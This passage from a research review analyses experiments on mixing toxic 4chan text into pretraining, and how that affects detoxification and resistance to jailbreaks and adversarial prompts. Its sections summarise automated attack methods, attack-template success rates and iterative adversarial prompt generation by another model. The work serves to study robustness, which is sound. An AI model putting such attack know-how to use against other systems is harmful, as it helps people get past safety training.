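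√(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.9 points

so the gap of 7.5 points is barely more than one standard error. Even if pairing removed the sampling error completely, the gap would be only about 1.5 times the error from training. This is a rough calculation, because Chang and colleagues' models had safety training and the steered copies did not. Part of the 3.44 points also comes from the seed used in that safety training, a source of variation that the steered copies lack.

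### The nearest later test

Apart from the test by Li and colleagues, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested adversarial prompts on models that differ only in the share of toxic text in their pretraining data. Chang and colleagues came closest, but their 25 datasets differ in source, filtering and deduplication at once.

Chang and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining data can affect robustness. The choice of dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, though the confidence interval is wide (12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for another 32%, and the safety-training seed for the rest. It is therefore plausible that toxic text affects robustness, but detecting an effect would take several pretraining runs per mixture. Using three base models per dataset reduced the error in the study's estimates from 3.44 to 1.99 points.

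The choice of dataset had much less influence on which prompts worked. Failure-to-refuse rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same base model, 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same dataset, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different datasets. Of the 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same dataset. An attack that looks weak against one model trained on 4chan data might therefore work well against another trained on the same data.

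Chang and colleagues published their models and the judged result for each prompt. No new training is needed to compare how often adversarial prompts succeeded against the models trained with and without Reddit posts. That comparison would test the effect of forum text rather than toxicity.

### How much is damage?

Strong steering also damaged the 10% copy more than the clean copy, leaving them with losses of 3.23 and 2.88 respectively. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a usable answer, so this damage alone could explain why the 10% copy complied less often.

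Li and colleagues did not attack the 10% copy under medium steering. That would have been a fairer comparison, because the copy's loss there was 2.85, close to that of the strongly steered clean copy. If the attack success rate in that test were still well below 46%, damage would not explain the difference.

Another option is to exclude nonsensical answers. Chang and colleagues calculated their rates only from answers that passed an automatic check for repetition and for echoes of the prompt. If Li and colleagues kept the answers from the 4chan copies, applying such a check to them would require no new attacks.

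It is also unclear why steering against toxicity should reduce compliance with harmful requests. Some requests are for hateful text, which the steering would suppress directly. For the others, the toxicity direction may overlap with a broader concept of harm, in which case a clearer concept of toxicity might help. Alternatively, any steering of that strength may disrupt the model enough to spoil its answers. A random-direction control would help distinguish these explanations, but both these results and the toxicity results lack one.

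### Attacks that look for toxic language

An older experiment is more relevant to toxicity because it measured how abusive a model became under attack. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they removed the documents that Detoxify scored as most toxic and repeated the rest, so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

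The researchers also trained models on data that kept the toxic text but treated it differently. In conditional training, they put a marker before each sentence to label it good or bad, then used the "good" marker when generating text. In unlikelihood training, the model learned to make toxic sentences less probable.

Another language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, wrote adversarial prompts over ten rounds, starting from a set of especially provocative RealToxicityPrompts openings. The researchers ran this search ten times for each model tested and tracked the average toxicity of that model's replies.

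The filtered model was significantly more robust than the unfiltered one. Korbak and colleagues show the filtered model's scores only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. But the toxicity of every model's replies kept rising with each round, with no clear sign of levelling off after ten rounds. This fits the view that toxicity is a propensity that filtering can weaken but not remove.

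Keeping the toxic text but labeling it also worked well. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditionally trained model. The model trained with unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity, but it did very badly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

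These models had no later detoxification, so the results don't contradict Li and colleagues' prediction about treated models.

In one comparison, Korbak and colleagues treated the ordinary model by introducing the good and bad markers late, for only the last 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens of training. Both versions ended up more toxic under attack than the model that had the markers from the start, although the difference was less consistent for the 1.6-billion-token version. Plain exposure followed by treatment was therefore worse here than labelled exposure throughout. They did not give the filtered model the same late treatment, which they would also have needed to do to test the exposure hypothesis.

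### Attacks on models with safety data

Sam and colleagues ran Li and colleagues' automated attack on their own models, which had received safety data at different points in pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the timing made no noticeable difference to how easily the models broke. The model trained only on safe text was not visibly easier to attack than the others, so this test provides no evidence that avoiding unsafe material in pretraining hurts robustness.

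Timing mattered only with SafeBeam, the decoding method that discards partial answers likely to lead to the unsafe-text marker. With SafeBeam, the models that switched to safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were significantly more robust than both the model that had it from the start and the safe-only model. The results therefore support delaying safety data as a defense against adversarial jailbreaks only when SafeBeam is used, although Sam and colleagues describe the benefit as general in their discussion.

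The safe-only model apparently had no markers in its pretraining text, so its weakness under SafeBeam is not evidence about the effect of exposure to toxic text itself.

Of the other three models, the one with safety data from the start had the clearest separation and was the safest with SafeBeam on ordinary harmful requests, but under attack it was less safe than the models that started later. A clearer internal distinction between safe and unsafe text therefore did not make a model harder to attack, even with SafeBeam, which relies on that distinction. This is some evidence against the idea that 4chan text makes a model harder to attack by giving it a clearer concept of toxicity, but each start time had only one pretraining run, so chance could have changed the order.

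## Other mixtures and larger models

The best toxic share that Li and colleagues found, 10%, is hard to apply to another training run. In their experiment, that share was about 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. In a longer run, 2 billion tokens would be less than 10% of the text, so a developer would have to choose between matching the share and matching the token count.

### A share or an amount?

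The table converts the shares in the 4chan series to token counts for a run of 600 billion tokens, the length that Sam and colleagues used for models of 1.7 billion parameters.

| Toxic share | 4chan tokens in the series | Same amount, as a share of 600 billion | Same share, in tokens | Passes through the 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0–1.1 billion | 0.2% | 30 billion | 5 |
| 10% | 2.0–2.2 billion | 0.3–0.4% | 60 billion | 11 |
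| 20% | 4.0–5.0 billion | 0.7–0.8% | 120 billion | 21 |
| 25% | 5.6 billion | 0.9% | 150 billion | 27 |

Li and colleagues do not report the size of the whole /pol/ dataset, so the last column assumes it is about 5.6 billion tokens, the amount in the 25% mixture. At that size, /pol/ data can make up 10% of a training run without repetition only if the run is no longer than 56 billion tokens.

Merullo and colleagues found that a fact had to appear about the same number of times, whether early or late in training, before a model represented it simply. This suggests that learning a concept of toxicity may depend on the amount of toxic text rather than its share of the data. The model's toxicity before detoxification more plausibly depends on the share, since a base model tends to write each kind of text about as often as it appears in the training data. If both guesses are right, a longer run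 could give the model a clear concept of toxicity from a much smaller share of toxic text, leaving less toxic output to suppress. The best share would then fall as training gets longer, and 10% of 600 billion tokens would be far too much.

The published results can't settle this because every copy was trained on the same amount of clean text, so the share and the amount of 4chan text rose together. Saved checkpoints would allow a rough test. If the posts were spread evenly through training, the 20% copy had seen about as much 4chan text a little under halfway through as the 10% copy had by the end. Steering both would compare about the same amount of 4chan text at two shares, although the partly trained copy would also be a weaker model.

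### How toxic is ordinary web text?

Gehman and colleagues found in 2020 that the Perspective API flagged 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training data, and Welbl and colleagues found in 2021 that it flagged 0.6% of those in C4. Both figures count documents that a classifier flagged, whereas Li and colleagues' 10% counts tokens that came from a certain website, so comparing them doesn't show that the 10% mixture went far beyond anything on the web.

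Counting toxic documents ignores their length, and most of a flagged document may be harmless. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, collected about 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed the Dolma corpus's toxicity filter, then scored them again sentence by sentence. They classed sentences containing 34 million tokens (16%) as definitely toxic. Another 81 million tokens were in possibly toxic sentences, and 97 million, nearly half, were in harmless ones. They mixed this text into about 4 billion tokens of training data, so the toxic share was 5% by document but less than 1% when counting only definitely toxic sentences.

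A source label overcounts in a similar way, since Perspective scored only 37% of /pol/ posts above 0.5. Putting the 10% mixture on the classifier's scale, with 0.6% for the C4 part, gives

0.10 × 37% + 0.90 × 0.6% ≈ 4.2%

This is almost exactly the figure for GPT-2's training data. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation treats posts and web pages as equally long and the scores come from different versions of Perspective. Other counts for mixed corpora are similar, though: 4.14% of 2,000-token samples for Prabhumoye and colleagues and 3.39% of sentences for Trhlik and colleagues.

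So the 10% mixture may contain no more flagged text than a lightly filtered web corpus. It is unusual in that nearly all its toxic text comes from one forum and its baseline, C4, is so clean. A developer whose corpus resembles GPT-2's may therefore already have the amount of toxic text that Li and colleagues had to add. Replacing a tenth of that corpus with 4chan posts would raise the flagged share to about 7.6%, close to the 7.9% in the 20% mixture, where toxicity after steering was rising again. I would not rely on the decimals, but the advice to add 10% seems specific to C4.

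### Width, training length and repetition

Under the superposition account, extra examples of a rare concept should improve its representation less in a wider model, which has more room to keep the concept separate from others. Overlap between directions shrinks as a model gets wider, so a model four times as wide as Olmo-1B would have about half as much.

Two studies of real models found similar effects of size. In Merullo and colleagues' study, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo needed fewer than half as many appearances of a fact as OLMo-1B. In Rathi and Radford's study, the gap in probe accuracy between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data shrank as the models got larger. If the same holds for toxicity, a larger model should do best with a smaller share of toxic text, and its lead over a model trained only on clean text should also be smaller.

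If steering instead works mainly by moving the model away from 4chan's style, the lead could persist or even grow at larger sizes, because larger models should separate two sources more easily. Training models of a second size would help show which explanation is right and whether the result matters for the models people use.

There is some evidence that bad text in general does less harm to larger models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the web archive behind C4, and made five filtered versions of it. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would ever do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough passes,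 and it overtook the filtered versions earlier in larger models.

The researchers then added web documents with their words shuffled into random order. The 330-million-parameter model eventually reached a lower loss with most amounts of this shuffled text than with none. They suspect that a larger model can distinguish shuffled text from real text and still learn from which words appear together.

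For a developer, this would mean that a bad source reduces general ability less in a larger model, so the model could tolerate a larger toxic share, though it wouldn't necessarily benefit from one. Mohri and colleagues report losses, not toxicity, and their filters screen for things like repetition and non-English text. They also predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would beat training on data selected by one standard filter only at about 10³⁰ operations or more. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 700 times the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the pool once.

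Repeating the toxic text probably lowers its best share of the training data. Mohri and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same data. Four passes through 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan supply 22 billion tokens, or 3.7% of a 600-billion-token run. Further passes would teach the model less about toxicity but still give it more abuse to imitate. A developer who wanted a higher share would do better to add a second source of toxic text.

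### The search for replications

No English-language paper up to October 2026 appears to have repeated the 4chan series, whether at the same model size, at a different size, or with another toxic source. A replication in another language is harder to rule out. Mohri and colleagues and Rathi and Radford cite the series but do not test it. Rathi and Radford also list it as evidence that removing undesired content can make correct refusals harder to elicit. That goes further than the experiments did, because Li and colleagues never trained their models to refuse anything.

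The most similar experiment is by Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same month as the 4chan paper and does not cite it. They took the official OLMo-1B shortly before the end of its pretraining and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion tokens with the Reddit text. They trained one version normally on all of that text and another only on the harmless sentences. They ran each version three times, with different Reddit documents and a different order each time.

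Training on the toxic text made the model's output more toxic and made toxicity easier to read from its activations, as in the 4chan series. The harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the probes. This suggests that models learn to recognise abuse from abusive text rather than from forum text in general, a question the 4chan series leaves open. The comparison isn't quite even, since the harmless version had 97 million tokens of Reddit text and the toxic one had 212 million.

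In a smaller test with one seed, Wang and colleagues varied the toxic text from 2% to 32% of a billion tokens. The probes kept improving up to the highest share. So the dip at 10% in the 4chan series, if it is real, probably doesn't happen because too many examples blur the concept.

Their own method, SLUNG, keeps the toxic sentences in the text as context but doesn't train the model to produce them. One version ignores the prediction error on toxic tokens, and the other penalises the model for making them likely. Both gave better probes and less toxic output than ordinary training on the same text, and they kept this advantage after fine-tuning on 150,000 instructions and answers. SLUNG therefore made better use of the toxic text than ordinary training did, much like the labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues tried.

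This doesn't show whether the model with plain exposure ended up less toxic than the unexposed one after fine-tuning, which is the 4chan claim. Wang and colleagues plot those scores but don't give the numbers, and they didn't try steering or DPO. Adding both would take little compute, because each of their training runs took at most 144 processor-hours. But the experiment would still only test late exposure, which may work differently from mixing toxic text in throughout pretraining.

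### A confirming experiment

A better test would train every model on the same total number of tokens, such as the 22.3 billion of the 10% copy. Each mixture would have two versions, one with high-scoring /pol/ posts and one with low-scoring ones, to separate the effect of abuse from that of forum style. A model trained on C4 alone would be the baseline for measuring the effect of forum text in either version.

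Most of the shares should be below 5%, because ordinary corpora probably fall in this range and Li and colleagues have no results between 0% and 5%. One possible set is 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Their DPO scores suggest that much of the benefit appears at low shares. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 5% copy showed 59% of the improvement that the 10% copy did. The 10% mixture may also run short of posts. If 37% of the 4chan text scores above 0.5, that leaves about 2.1 billion tokens, which is slightly too few.

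Researchers would train each mixture at two sizes, perhaps 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They would steer every model at several strengths, choose the target losses before seeing any toxicity scores, and compare the models at those losses. The steering directions should come from data not used in the test. Wang and colleagues kept their data separate in this way. They fitted their probes to CivilComments, a set of labelled online comments, and measured output toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

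How many seeds would this take? Suppose the aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points between two mixtures, at the usual 5% significance level. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, each mixture needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7σ² / δ²

runs. With δ = 4 and σ = 3, that is 15.7 × 9 / 16, or 8.8. The true number is a little higher, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same few runs.

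| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per mixture, by the formula | Runs per mixture, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.9 | 6 |
| 3 points | 8.8 | 10 |
| 3.44 points | 11.6 | 13 |
| 5 points | 24.5 | 26 |

Li and colleagues draw error bars but print no values, so we have to assume a value for σ. The 3.44 points come from Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, which measured failures to refuse, and toxicity scores could vary more or less. If they vary about as much, the difference between two mixtures with two runs each has a standard error of 3.44 points. The 10% copy's 18-point lead on ToxiGen after weak steering is more than five times that. Its 3.8-point lead on RealToxicityPrompts is barely larger than the standard error, so a repeat could easily reverse it.

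Thirteen runs of every mixture would take a lot of compute, and fewer are enough to answer the main question. Five seeds at each of five shares give 25 toxic runs and 25 harmless ones, enough to detect an average difference of 4 points even if σ is nearly 5. Finding the exact minimum is harder, so extra seeds could then go to the two or three shares that look best.

At the smaller size, this comes to 11 mixtures and 55 runs, which would take at most 10,600 processor-hours at the speed Li and colleagues report. That is about as long as two of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs. The 3-billion-parameter models would take roughly three times as long on the same text, bringing the total for both sizes to about 42,000 processor-hours.
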